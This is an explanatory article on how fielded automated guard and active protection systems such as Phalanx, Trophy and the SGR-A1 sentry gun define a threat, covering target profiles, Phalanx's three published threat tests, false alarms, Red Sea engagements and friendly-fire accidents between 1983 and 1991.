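# How fielded automated guard and active protection systems define a threat

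## What automated guard systems are and what a threat definition does

An automated guard system is a weapon that uses its own sensors to watch for one kind of danger. It can fire on what it finds, or aim at it and wait for a person to fire. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the idea to the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory built the Mark 56, an automatic air defence system. By 2017, at least 89 countries owned automatic air defences.

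An automated guard system's threat definition is the full set of conditions under which it treats something as a danger and may act against it. Unlike a human lookout, a machine cannot recognise an attack without a description of one, so people must specify in advance how a dangerous object will appear on a radar or a camera, where and when the definition applies, and what the weapon may do when something matches.

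### Ship guns, vehicle defences and sentry guns

A close-in weapon system is a short-range automatic gun or missile launcher, usually on a ship, that destroys incoming missiles and aircraft. The best-known example is the American Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that entered service in 1980 aboard the carrier USS Coral Sea. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file describes it as the inner layer of a ship's protection, against threats that have got past the fleet's other defences. Phalanx by itself searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages (fires on) targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. An older Navy fact sheet, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, says that separate systems usually perform these functions.

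An active protection system protects a vehicle by detecting an incoming rocket or missile and stopping it before it hits. Israel's Trophy, which protects tanks and heavy troop carriers, finds the projectile with radar and fires a burst of small metal slugs at it. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, a 2016 briefing for the US Congress, attributes interest in such equipment largely to Israel's experience. In the 2006 war in Lebanon, anti-tank missiles hit about 50 Israeli Merkava tanks and penetrated about 20, with 23 crew casualties. In Gaza in 2014, with Trophy on the newer Merkavas, Israel had no confirmed tank losses. The briefing also credits heavier armour and changed tactics, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that Trophy reduced losses.

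Sentry guns are the rarest of the three. A sentry gun is a fixed, sensor-aimed gun that monitors an area for people or vehicles. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models, compared with 17 active protection systems. One of those models is the SGR-A1, which the South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea. It combines cameras, heat and motion detectors and a machine gun. Human Rights Watch (2012) describes it as able to detect people and to fire if a human gives the command, though accounts differ on whether it could also fire without one. It protects a stretch of ground and the soldiers who would otherwise have to stand there.

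Militaries automated the defences of ships and vehicles because missiles can arrive faster than a crew can respond. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers five kilometres in about fifteen seconds, and a ship's crew would have to notice it, agree on what it was, aim and fire within that time. A tank crew has far less time. The Congressional Research Service quotes a Congressional Budget Office calculation that a hypothetical system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher was at least 400 metres away. A person needs roughly that long just to press a button on seeing an expected light, without deciding whether to press it, so the interceptor has to launch without anyone's approval.

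StrategyPage (2010) gives the tedium of guard duty as one reason for building unmanned guard towers along the Korean demilitarized zone. "Human soldiers can easily fall asleep," a Samsung Techwin spokesman told Stars and Stripes, in a remark that Stilwell repeats in *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ*. The company sells robot sentries and so has an interest in saying this, but the complaint about human sentries is an old one, and the zone is 250 kilometres long. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) adds low morale and exhaustion to the problems with human sentries.

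The threat definition matters more when the motive for automation is speed than when it is boredom. On a ship or a tank, the system has to fire too quickly for a person to check the decision, so the written rule has to be good enough to act on unchecked. Where boredom is the motive, the system replaces the person only for the hours of watching. Someone walking towards a fence leaves time for an operator to look at the picture and decide what to do, and Boulanin and Verbruggen suggest that sentry guns, as their owners use them, are closer to armed surveillance systems. The rule in these systems mostly determines when to alert an operator.

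### From sensor to force

Richard Moyes describes the process all these machines share in *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that presses for public scrutiny of weapons. Sensors produce data about the outside world, and a machine analyses the data against conditions that somebody encoded earlier. If the data meet the conditions, the machine applies force at a particular time and place. People decide beforehand how long the process may run and over what area, but no human takes part between the sensing and the use of force.

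The steps can be very simple. In a pressure-activated landmine, the sensor is a plate, the analysis is a spring that gives way under enough weight, and the force is an explosion. Trophy's analysis is much more complex, because the system has to detect the projectile, track it, determine whether it endangers the vehicle and calculate where to intercept it. But both systems apply force when a measurement meets a stored condition, and Moyes wants them compared on that basis.

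Moyes uses the chain to divide weapons into two classes. With an ordinary rifle, artillery shell or aircraft bomb, a person decides "where and when" to apply force. The weapon needs only a position and a time, so the target can be anything, such as a bridge or a parked lorry. This remains true if a computer helps with the aiming. Weapons in the second class apply force to a "what". When a ship's commander switches Phalanx to automatic, the commander has chosen a kind of object to shoot at, and what the radar detects determines when and exactly where in the sky Phalanx fires. Naval mines, some torpedoes and missile defences also belong to this class.

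The same machine can fall on either side of this line without any change to its hardware. A sentry gun may detect a figure in the dark and turn toward it, then wait for an operator to study the video before firing. It then applies force at a specific place and time, because a person has looked at the particular target. If the gun instead fires based on its own analysis of the camera images, it applies force to a type of target.

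In the second class, the user knows less about what the weapon will strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It applies the label to close-in weapon systems and active protection systems already in use, though some governments would reserve it for far more complex machines. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that whoever activates such a weapon therefore cannot determine in advance exactly what it will strike, or when. The user knows the target description and has to infer what might appear that fits it.

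### The profile and the things it stands for

The intended target set is what the designers meant the system to act against, such as anti-ship missiles or rockets on course to hit a tank. The target profile is the part of the threat definition written as sensor data, such as speed, heading, heat or shape. Although the designers care about the intended target set, the system can only check whether an object matches the profile.

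Moyes's clearest illustration is the landmine. An anti-personnel mine is meant to be set off by a person, but it cannot detect a person. A common version detects a pressure of more than 10 kilograms. An anti-vehicle mine is meant to be set off by a vehicle, and its profile might be a pressure of more than 150 kilograms. These figures are indicative. A later podcast, *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), puts the weights at five or ten kilograms for the first kind and perhaps thirty, fifty or more for the second. Anything that presses harder than 150 kilograms also presses harder than 10, so the second profile sits wholly inside the first. But the intended targets, people and vehicles, are separate classes, and the designers have had to tell them apart with a single pressure threshold.

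An object can be an intended target, match the target profile, both, or neither. A soldier who steps on an anti-personnel mine is an intended target and matches the profile. Most objects are not intended targets and do not match. A goat heavier than 10 kilograms matches the anti-personnel mine's profile without being an intended target, and so does a farmer. A vehicle that presses on an anti-vehicle mine with less than 150 kilograms is an intended target but does not match the profile, so the mine does not detonate.

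A false alarm occurs when something harmless or friendly meets the threat definition. A missed threat occurs when a real danger does not meet it, or meets it while the system is not permitted to act. Changing the number on the scale tends to reduce one kind of error and increase the other. If *T* is the intended target set and *P* is the set of things that match the profile, false alarms come from the part of *P* outside *T*, and missed threats from the part of *T* outside *P*. A perfect profile would make *P* and *T* identical. A torpedo triggered by the engine noise of one particular enemy ship may come close to this, but a spring trigger does not.

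The harm caused by a mismatch between a weapon's target profile and its user's intended targets depends heavily on what else is in the area. Moyes imagines a commander who wants to hit armoured vehicles using a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines in general. If the area contains five armoured vehicles and fifteen civilian cars, all equally good matches, the first shot has a one in four chance of hitting a military target. If the civilian cars leave, the shot is certain to hit one, even though the profile hasn't changed. A false alarm rate can therefore be stated only for a profile in a particular place.

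Time also matters. Moyes observes that as a system meets more objects, the gap between what people intended and what the system does becomes more likely to cause an unintended result. If each harmless object has a one in a thousand chance of matching, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after *n* encounters is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10 percent after a hundred encounters and about 63 percent after a thousand. A guard system that stays on for months beside a busy shipping lane is likely to meet far more harmless objects than one that a captain switches on for ten minutes under attack, so it has a greater chance of raising a false alarm.

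### Signs of danger and intent

No sensor measures intent to do harm, which is what people usually mean when they call something a threat. According to the ICRC, these weapons measure heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that air defence systems generally identify threats by trajectory and velocity alone. These are good signs of an attacking missile because very little else flies fast and straight at a warship, but a harmless object flying the same way would show the same signs.

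Minor and colleagues describe the process as a series of translations. Designers reduce a human idea of the target to a pattern of data, and in use the machine compares incoming data with that pattern. Errors can arise at either stage. The designers may have picked a sign that harmless things share, so that even a flawless sensor will produce false alarms, or the sensor may misread a sound sign. Moyes calls a profile a "bundle of assumptions" about the outside world, which seems right and explains why it matters so much to use the weapon only where those assumptions hold.

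According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to identify any human in the demilitarized zone as an enemy. Its sensors detect a person, and the system treats that person as hostile solely because of the location, on the assumption that civilians do not enter the zone. Velez-Green thinks this is reasonable for the Korean border but says it would do more harm than good on the border between the United States and Mexico, where most people who cross are no military threat.

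### The other parts of a threat definition

A match with the profile leads to force only if the system's other conditions allow it, so the profile is only one part of a threat definition, and often the least informative. Official descriptions and the policy literature together suggest seven parts.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Which sensor readings count as a danger | A radar signature with a certain speed and direction |
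| Exclusions | What holds fire although the profile matches | A safety zone for friendly troops near a vehicle |
| Place | Where the rule applies | The surroundings of one ship, or a fenced strip of border |
| Time | When the rule applies, and for how long | The period for which a commander has switched the system on |
| Operating mode | Whether the system stands by, advises an operator or fires by itself | A sentry gun that raises an alarm and waits |
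| Permitted response | What the system may do about a match | A spoken warning, an alarm, an interceptor |
| End condition | When the engagement stops | Phalanx's check that it has destroyed the target, followed by cease fire |

The parts of a threat definition can make up for one another's weaknesses. International rules allow forces to lay certain landmines only inside a marked, fenced area that soldiers monitor, so that civilians stay out. The rules restrict place but don't change the crude pressure profile. The 10-kilogram spring still can't distinguish threats from harmless things, but far fewer harmless things can reach it.

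Exclusions can sometimes prevent false alarms. Moyes writes their general form as "x, unless the proximity of y or z", and gives the example of a ship's missile defence that stops firing when it identifies an aircraft about to cross its line of fire. But an exclusion is itself a profile, because the system has to recognise the aircraft by its radar signature. It can miss a real aircraft or hold fire for something that only resembles one. Each added exclusion gives the operator another pattern to understand, with its own mismatches. Moyes is therefore comfortable with exclusions at sea, where few kinds of protected object turn up, but wary of them in towns.

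A system can also miss a threat because it does not have permission to respond. The Congressional Research Service observes that crews could switch off an active protection system when soldiers are on foot nearby, or when the vehicle is among civilians, to avoid hurting bystanders. A rocket that arrived then might fit the target profile, but the system would not respond. Improving the radar would not help, because the cause is the operating mode. Whether this counts as a failure is debatable, since the commander chose to accept the risk to spare the people next to the vehicle.

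### What the public can know

The exact contents of these definitions are mostly secret. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that the parameters close-in weapon systems and active protection systems use to rank targets are classified, and that too little information is available on the rules governing when air defence systems may fire to compare them in detail. Outsiders have to rely on official descriptions, accident investigations and manufacturers' statements, which vary in reliability.

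Official descriptions tend to be reliable about what a system measures, but they usually omit the values. They can also be vague about results. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reported in its review for 2019 that the US Army and Marine Corps had run 62 live-fire tests of Trophy, some of them in rain or against cluttered backgrounds. It said that in an earlier phase, under basic range conditions, Trophy had countered most of the threats. It did not say how many, or how often the system reacted to something harmless. Those details were to go into a separate report.

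Manufacturers tend to give conclusions rather than figures. *TROPHY*, the product page from Leonardo DRS, which offers the system in the United States, describes an "extremely low false alarm rate" proven over years of testing and operations, but gives no rate. The page is more useful for understanding how the system defines a threat. Trophy engages only threats that endanger the vehicle it is protecting, and users can set the zones in which it protects. A seller has little reason to misdescribe these features. Accident investigations are the most revealing of the three kinds of source because an investigator has to explain why a particular object met the conditions that day, but they are available only when something went badly wrong and a government chose to publish the findings.

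Sources disagree about whether South Korea ever deployed the SGR-A1 sentry gun in the demilitarized zone. In July 2010 StrategyPage reported that South Korea had begun installing armed unmanned towers along the zone. The same week Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), relying on the Yonhap news agency, reported only a trial at a guard post on the southern side, with more to follow if it succeeded. Five years later Velez-Green wrote that several SGR-A1s were reportedly operational there. Boulanin and Verbruggen, writing in 2017, say that the weapon was already retired and had never been fielded in the zone, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. They add that the South Korean army had tried it out in Afghanistan and Iraq. The 2010 trial probably took place, but there is little evidence of any further use on the Korean border. The SGR-A1 is therefore most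 useful as a record of how engineers specified a sentry gun, since very little evidence shows how well that specification worked in use.

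## How ship guns decide that an incoming object is a threat

Phalanx is probably the automated guard system whose threat definition outsiders know best. The choice of targets goes back to 21 October 1967, when Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. Bob Stoner, who served on a US destroyer in the 1960s, writes in a 2009 history of the gun for the reference site NavWeaps that navies had built their air defences against crewed aircraft. They had little that could stop a small, fast, low-flying missile, which even a small country could buy. General Dynamics designed Phalanx to stop such missiles, and the gun's target profile needed only a few measurements of movement.

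### From the first echo to the last shot

Phalanx has two radars. The upper one searches, turning 90 times a minute, and the lower one follows a single target closely enough to aim at it. In Stoner's account of the automatic mode, when the search radar detects an object at 10 nautical miles, the software starts a track and compares it with a stored "threat logic" to determine whether the gun will engage the object and how urgently. The tracking radar locks on at about 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles, or at a better range if the software calculates one.

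Other published distances differ. Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, puts the gun's opening fire at 2,000 yards (1.8 km), while a separate data page on NavWeaps gives 4,000 yards (3.6 km) for the 1988 version. An old fact sheet, FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, lists the range as classified. As a rough example, suppose the tracking radar takes over at 8 km and the gun fires at 2 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, would cover the 6 km between in 20 seconds. It would then be less than 7 seconds from the ship.

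In manual mode, the sequence is the same up to firing. The software identifies a threat and the console shows a recommendation to fire, but an operator fires the gun.

The system must first detect the object, which is difficult because waves, rain and coastline also reflect radar, and their echoes can be far stronger than a missile's. Phalanx separates the missile's echo from the others using the Doppler effect, the change in a returning wave's frequency when the object reflecting it is moving towards or away from the radar. *Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx*, a 1997 article by Rzemien and Roulette from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that advised the US Navy on this radar, reports what engineers found when they recorded its raw data at sea. The original specification had underestimated the echoes from sea and land. Breaking waves could return brief, strong echoes that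 registered as detections, and the radar gave more false detections than its designers expected. The engineers adjusted the receiver and adopted more realistic models.

On one ship in the Arabian Gulf, false detections rose when the ship's two Phalanx mounts were transmitting together, because pulses from one were arriving in step with the other's. A small change in the timing of the pulses fixed the problem. A false detection like this is not yet a false alarm, since the supposed object still has to meet the rest of the threat definition, but the software does have to evaluate it.

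Once the gun is firing, the tracking radar follows both the target and the outgoing bullets. The software works out how closely the bullets will pass the target and corrects the aim to bring that distance to zero. It counts the target as destroyed if the target disappears from the radar, because it has exploded or hit the sea, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The gun then moves to the next threat or ceases fire. Phalanx can process up to six threats at a time.

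The software also uses a profile to decide whether it has destroyed a target. If it registers a kill too late, the gun wastes ammunition. The original magazine held 989 rounds, enough for only about 20 seconds of continuous fire. If it registers a kill too early, the gun may stop firing while a damaged missile is still approaching. The 1988 version matched the length of the burst to the type of target, which saved ammunition and let the gun engage more targets before reloading.

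Goalkeeper, a Dutch 30-millimetre gun that entered service at about the same time as the smaller-calibre Phalanx, follows much the same sequence. One radar searches for and ranks threats, and a second tracks the chosen one. The system runs automatically from detection to destruction, then moves to the next target. Published figures put the time from detection to kill at about five and a half seconds for a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. Goalkeeper can rule out friendly tracks using identification friend or foe, a coded radio question and answer by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. Phalanx cannot do this, according to Stoner, and this is the most important difference in how the two systems define a threat.

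### The three tests

Official descriptions of Phalanx list threat evaluation as a step but don't give the rule it uses. Stoner describes the rule as three questions. Boulanin and Verbruggen repeat these questions in their survey but cite Stoner, so the two accounts are a single unofficial source.

1. *Is the object getting closer to the ship?* The software discards anything outbound. An object that is moving away can't hit the ship unless it turns back, so this test loses very little, and it removes every passing aircraft once the aircraft has gone by.
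2. *Could it manoeuvre to hit the ship?* The software considers the object's heading in relation to the ship, and its speed. Some missiles turn or dive late in their flight, so a rule that demanded a collision course from the outset would leave the decision very late.
3. *Does its speed fall between a minimum and a maximum?* The minimum keeps out birds, most boats and other slow things. Stoner gives no reason for the maximum. It may serve to reject readings too fast to be a real target, or targets too fast for the gun to hit.

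An object must pass all three tests, so each test can only shrink the set of things that match.

The operator can adjust both speed limits by hand, so the crew partly decides what counts as a threat. Two ships with identical guns could treat the same slow aircraft differently. The designers can't check every combination of settings against the traffic a ship will meet, and some responsibility for false alarms shifts to whoever set the limits.

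The two published versions differ on the second test. In Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey, the test is whether the target "will" hit if it follows its predicted path, and they add that Phalanx engages only targets that are aiming at the point it defends. In Stoner's version, the test is whether the target *could* hit, so an aircraft on course to pass a kilometre away may well count as a threat, though it would not under the survey's wording. Stoner's wording is more likely to be right because the survey was paraphrasing it, but confirming this would require access to the unpublished software.

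A combat case is consistent with either wording. Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the battleship Missouri in February 1991. According to Naval Gazing, neither came close enough to trigger the ship's Phalanx, and later analysis showed that the gun was tracking and would have engaged a missile that endangered the ship. If that is correct, the tests correctly excluded two missiles that were meant to sink the ship. The rule concerns danger to one ship, which the radar can estimate from an object's movement, so it can exclude a hostile object that does not endanger that ship.

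### An object that would pass a kilometre away

An example with illustrative numbers, not taken from any real system, shows how broad the word "could" is. Suppose an object flies at 300 metres per second along a straight line that passes 1,000 metres from the ship. That distance is its closest approach, the nearest it would come to the ship if it kept its course and speed.

When the object has 8,000 metres left to fly before its closest approach, the ship lies almost directly ahead of it. The distance between them is shrinking at about 298 metres per second, compared with 300 for an object aimed straight at the ship. The passing object therefore easily satisfies the first test, and we can assume its speed satisfies the third.

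For the second test, the software needs some estimate of how hard the object would have to turn. An object that accelerates sideways at a steady rate *a* for a time *t* moves sideways by *d* = ½*at*², so the acceleration it needs is

*a* = 2*d*/*t*²

The object has 8,000/300, or about 26.7, seconds to move 1,000 metres sideways. That takes an acceleration of about 2.8 metres per second squared, or 0.3 *g*, where *g* is the acceleration of a falling body. An airliner turns that sharply when it banks at about 16 degrees. The object therefore counts as able to hit the ship.

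If the object holds its course until it has 2,000 metres left, it has only 6.7 seconds, and the same calculation gives about 4.6 *g*. A quarter of the distance requires sixteen times the acceleration because the formula divides by the square of the time. The formula is crude for so sharp a turn, and an object following a circular arc at constant speed would need about 3.7 *g*. A fighter might manage such a turn, but an airliner could not.

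The result of the second test thus depends on when the software applies it and how sharp a turn the rule allows for. Neither figure is public. With an invented limit of 1 *g*, the rule would cover anything due to pass within about 3.5 km of the ship when it had 8,000 metres left to fly. At 2,000 metres, it would cover only objects due to pass within about 220 metres. The definition starts broad and narrows as the object approaches. This suits a gun that loses little by aiming early and doesn't have to fire until late. If the limit were high enough to allow for the most agile missiles, the definition would narrow much less, and the object in the example would still count as a threat when the gun was ready to fire.

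A friendly fighter returning to its carrier on the same line and at the same speed as the object would produce the same numbers. The fighter is getting closer, it could turn and hit the ship, and its speed is within the limits. It is harmless only because its pilot does not intend to attack.

### When the gun cannot ask who is there

Identification friend or foe is the usual way to tell a friendly aircraft from an attacker. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that it is uncommon on close-in weapon systems, and Stoner says that Phalanx does not recognise a friendly aircraft's reply signal and leaves the decision to the threat software. If so, the gun's own rule does not take into account whether an aircraft is friendly, and a friendly aircraft is safe from an automatic Phalanx only when its movement does not meet all the threat criteria or when people have kept the aircraft and the armed gun apart.

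The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes a ship's gun swinging to aim at a passing airliner while sailors tell it "no", then lowering its barrel. This is consistent with the airliner meeting the tests as it approached and failing the first one as it flew away. The incident does not prove much by itself, however, and the crew may have had the gun in a mode that could not fire. Rzemien and Roulette write that the radar can estimate an aircraft's altitude by comparing echoes across its beams, and that the software can use this estimate in threat evaluation. This might help with aircraft overhead, but they do not say how much weight the software gives it.

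Another video, described in Jalopnik's *Watch As This Phalanx Close-In Weapon System*, shows a US Harrier jet making a fast practice attack run on the USS Germantown. The ship's unloaded Phalanx follows the jet and tries to shoot it down. The gun was working correctly by its own rule, because the Harrier was flying an attack and the radar could not measure the only facts that made it harmless, its nationality and the purpose of the exercise. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx did shoot down an American aircraft, after an officer gave the order to fire too early.

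The other way to protect friends is to keep the gun on standby until the crew expects an attack. The ship then depends on the crew to anticipate attacks. The Phalanx on the frigate Stark was on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987.

### Boats, helicopters and drones

The original definition excluded small boats, but in the 1990s the US Navy began to worry that they might dart out from behind merchant ships or oil platforms to attack. Rzemien and Roulette report tests of the search radar against two such boats, an attack boat about 12 metres long that could reach 20 metres per second and a 4-metre inflatable that could reach 8. A missile may travel fifteen times as fast as the attack boat. A minimum speed low enough to include both boats would also include ferries, fishing boats and pleasure craft. Many of these head towards a warship only because it is in their way, so at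 sea level movement no longer distinguishes the intended targets from other traffic.

The Navy's solution, Block 1B, first went aboard a ship in 1999. It added an infrared camera to the gun so that an operator could look at the object and decide whether to fire. According to an older U.S. Navy fact file, Phalanx automatically engages anti-ship missiles and aircraft, while a "man-in-the-loop" system deals with small fast boats, small aircraft flown by terrorists, helicopters and floating mines. The current U.S. Navy fact file adds drones to the targets that the camera helps the gun counter. In Britain, the Royal Navy's *Phalanx gun system receives 18m revamp* (2023) includes speedboats and jet skis among the gun's targets.

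Naval Gazing adds that crews could fire even the earliest guns at surface targets by hand, but that this was primitive and hard to do. The later version fires at boats in bursts of 50 rounds, pausing between them so that the operator can see whether the target is still a danger. Meanwhile, the search radar keeps looking for missiles, which the gun can still engage automatically. The weapon therefore uses two definitions of a threat at once. A missile's radar profile is enough to permit firing, but no profile is good enough for a boat, so a person has to judge from a picture instead.

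Rzemien and Roulette's findings support that division. The radar detected the boats adequately, but the tests had not established how often it would raise false alarms. The Navy would have had to answer that question before letting the system track surface targets automatically, because an automatic rule would have needed to ignore harmless boats as well as detect small ones.

Helicopters caused a different problem because their bodies and rotor blades move at different speeds. A hovering helicopter's body is not approaching the ship, so on its own it looks like background to a Doppler radar. The blades move very fast and return strongly shifted echoes. According to Naval Gazing, this could make a helicopter appear to the original Phalanx to be coming in much faster than it was, because the threat logic compared the blades' speed with its speed limits. The 1988 radar corrected the problem.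 Rzemien and Roulette describe how a radar processor can use the same effect to recognise helicopters, since a stationary source that also returns fast-moving echoes is very probably one.

The Navy has since fitted other weapons to the same sensors. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the Navy's test centre at Dahlgren, lists a mounting for laser weapons and a missile launcher called SeaRAM, which has a longer range than the gun. A longer range changes the threat definition even if the tests stay the same, because the system can act on its second test earlier, when more passing objects could still turn and hit the ship.

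### Phalanx on land

In 2004 the US Army asked for a defence against the rockets and mortar bombs falling on its bases in Iraq. The resulting system, C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), used a Phalanx mounted on a trailer and reached Iraq in 2005. The gun and its radars were much the same as at sea, but around Baghdad a bullet that missed its target would land in the streets instead of the water.

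The Army therefore changed the ammunition. The naval gun fires solid metal darts, while the land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air if they hit nothing. This makes rounds fired in a false alarm, and the many that miss a real target, less likely to kill anybody on the ground, though it does not prevent false alarms.

The definition became narrower on land. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the land version engages only incoming projectiles in the air, whereas the ship version also defends against fast boats. They attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing or harming bystanders. A car driving towards a base gate can be as much of a threat as a speedboat heading for a destroyer, but harmless cars approach gates far more often than harmless boats approach destroyers.

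The land version also uses more information. According to the NavWeaps data page, the system connects the gun to two Army radars that detect incoming rounds and calculate where they came from. This is possible because a mortar bomb has no engine and cannot steer, so gravity and air resistance determine its path once it leaves the tube. In principle, the same calculation can predict where the bomb will land. The naval rule is so broad because it considers whether an object could turn and hit, a question that hardly arises with mortar bombs.

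When the radars detect a round, the system switches on strobe lights to warn people to take cover and authorises the gun to fire. A sensible designer would demand weaker evidence for the warning than for firing, because a false warning sends soldiers into shelters unnecessarily, whereas a false engagement fires explosive rounds over a city.

Stoner reports that by 2008 more than 30 of these guns were protecting bases in the region, and a spokesman for Raytheon, which makes them, said that they had defeated 105 attacks. That figure comes from the seller and does not include how many rounds got through or how often the gun fired at something harmless, so it shows that the system could work in combat but not how reliably.

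### Two ships in the Red Sea

Phalanx had been in service at sea for more than four decades before it shot down a hostile missile. Few ships carrying it had come under missile attack, and most missiles fired at those ships had not come close enough to trigger the gun. On the night of 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. The destroyer USS Gravely shot it down without injury or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East.

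The official statement does not name the weapon, but four US officials told CNN that it was the ship's close-in weapon system (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). They said the missile came within a mile, whereas destroyers had stopped earlier ones at eight miles or more, and that this was the gun's first use in the campaign. A senior defence official confirmed to Military Times that the gun was used, and the paper's report put the distance at less than a nautical mile (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers a nautical mile in about six seconds.

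The Gravely case was a combat success against exactly the kind of object the designers had in mind in the 1970s. Any missile heading for the ship at a normal cruise-missile speed would pass all three tests. The case doesn't show how the rule performs on aircraft that only resemble a missile. The official declined to explain why the destroyer's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested to Military Times that it might have flown too low for the ship to detect it early, or that the ship might have tried another weapon and missed. It is unclear from these accounts whether the gun fired automatically or an operator approved the shot.

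On 6 December 2023, the destroyer USS Mason shot down a drone that had come from Houthi-controlled Yemen. Navy Times' *USS Mason shoots down another air drone in the Red Sea* (2023) quotes an official as saying that the drone was headed toward the ship but its intended target was unclear. According to The Maritime Executive's *USS Mason Involved in Sixth Shoot Down of Drone Launched from Yemen*, the captain decided the drone was a threat because it had come close enough to the ship.

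A week later, on 13 December, the Mason shot down another drone while answering a distress call from the tanker Ardmore Encounter. Houthi forces had tried to board the tanker from small boats and then fired two missiles that missed (CENTCOM, 2023). The drone "was heading directly at" the Mason, an official told ABC News (*US warship shoots suspected Houthi drone Red Sea*), but the Navy could not say whether the destroyer was the target. An official told Navy Times (*USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*, 2023) that the shooting was self-defence, but also did not identify the drone's target.

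The Mason almost certainly used some other weapon, since the gun's first use in the campaign came with Gravely in January. Its two engagements are still useful for judging the rule, because on 6 December a human captain, with far more information than a Phalanx has, relied on much the same signs. The drone was getting closer and could reach the ship, and the captain acted before anyone had established that its operators meant it to. That was easy to defend because the Houthis had been firing at shipping in those waters for weeks and the drone had no one aboard, so a mistake would only have destroyed a Houthi drone headed elsewhere. The same evidence would be a much weaker reason to fire on an aircraft that might have people in it, and none of Phalanx's three published tests checks whether anyone is aboard.

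## Cases in which ship guns fired on the wrong object

Five accidents with Phalanx guns between 1983 and 1996 killed six people, all on the gun's own side. Four happened in exercises and one in combat. Phalanx's three published tests check whether an object is approaching, whether it could turn to hit the ship and whether its speed is within limits. In each accident, the danger depended on something these tests don't cover, such as who had launched the object or which ship was behind it.

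Taiwanese and Japanese investigators announced what they found in two of the cases, but no investigation report on the two earliest American accidents appears to be public. The U.S. Navy's *JAG Manual Investigations*, an archived list of inquiries that the service posted online, has no entry for the 1989 accident in which the USS El Paso's gun killed an officer on another ship. Its two entries for that year concern an explosion aboard the battleship Iowa and a collision involving the USS Kincaid. The list covers only what the Navy chose to post, so an unpublished inquiry may well exist.

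### When a destroyed target is still dangerous

On 10 February 1983, the frigate USS Antrim fired its Phalanx at a target drone off the East Coast of the United States and hit it at close range. Debris bounced off the sea and struck the ship, killing a civilian instructor, and the drone's leftover fuel started a fire. The gun had engaged the right object but destroyed it too close to the ship to protect everyone aboard.

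On 13 October 1989, the USS El Paso's Phalanx hit a drone off the East Coast, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

A drone that has been hit can still pass all three tests as it falls. It keeps approaching because the hit does not remove its forward speed, and that speed may still be within the limits. It can no longer steer towards the ship, but a radar that measures position and movement cannot detect that the controls have stopped working.

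Phalanx's separate kill check may not have registered the kill, because a drone that loses power and falls in one piece does not necessarily disappear from the radar or abruptly change speed or direction. Alternatively, the software may have registered the kill and ended the engagement, and the search radar may then have detected the falling drone as a new object. Accounts of the accident describe a second engagement, which fits this explanation slightly better, but only the gun's records could show which explanation is correct.

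In a hypothetical case, a gun hits a drone flying at 200 metres per second at a height of 100 metres. Ignoring air resistance, the drone takes about 4.5 seconds to reach the water and travels another 900 metres. A gun firing 50 rounds a second can fire about 225 rounds in that time. The barrel has to follow the drone down. Rounds aimed at an object just above the waves travel close to the surface, and any that miss may reach a ship beyond it.

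The same figures help to explain what happened to Antrim. If the gun hits this drone 1,500 metres from the ship, the wreck falls about 600 metres short. If it hits the drone at 800 metres, the wreck is still about 20 metres above the water when it reaches the ship. More firing achieves nothing in the first case but might save lives in the second, so where the wreck will come down would be a better condition for ceasing fire than whether the target is destroyed.

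A damaged drone's path is hard to predict because the drone, unlike a mortar bomb, may tumble or glide. In the Antrim case, debris bounced off the water before reaching the ship, so even a correct forecast of where it would first land would not have been enough to tell whether it would reach the ship.

El Paso's gun also had no data on the Iwo Jima's position. The published tests cover only the target, not what lies behind it. Blocking the gun from firing when a friendly ship was in the line of fire would have saved the officer's life, even if the gun had still treated the wreck as a threat. Keeping other ships out of range during the exercise would also have saved him.

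### Decoys from a friendly ship

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was off Kuwait supporting the battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling Iraqi forces. Missouri launched chaff, thin metal strips that reflect radar to confuse a missile's guidance. Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff, and some rounds hit Missouri.

The US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a study of soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium, describes how Jarrett's gun hit Missouri from two to three miles away. The battleship's former executive officer estimated that four rounds had struck it. They had lost most of their energy, and all but one bounced off. The remaining round went through thin metal and a guest berth, and nobody was hurt. The only explanation given for the shooting is that "for some reason" the gun "malfunctioned".

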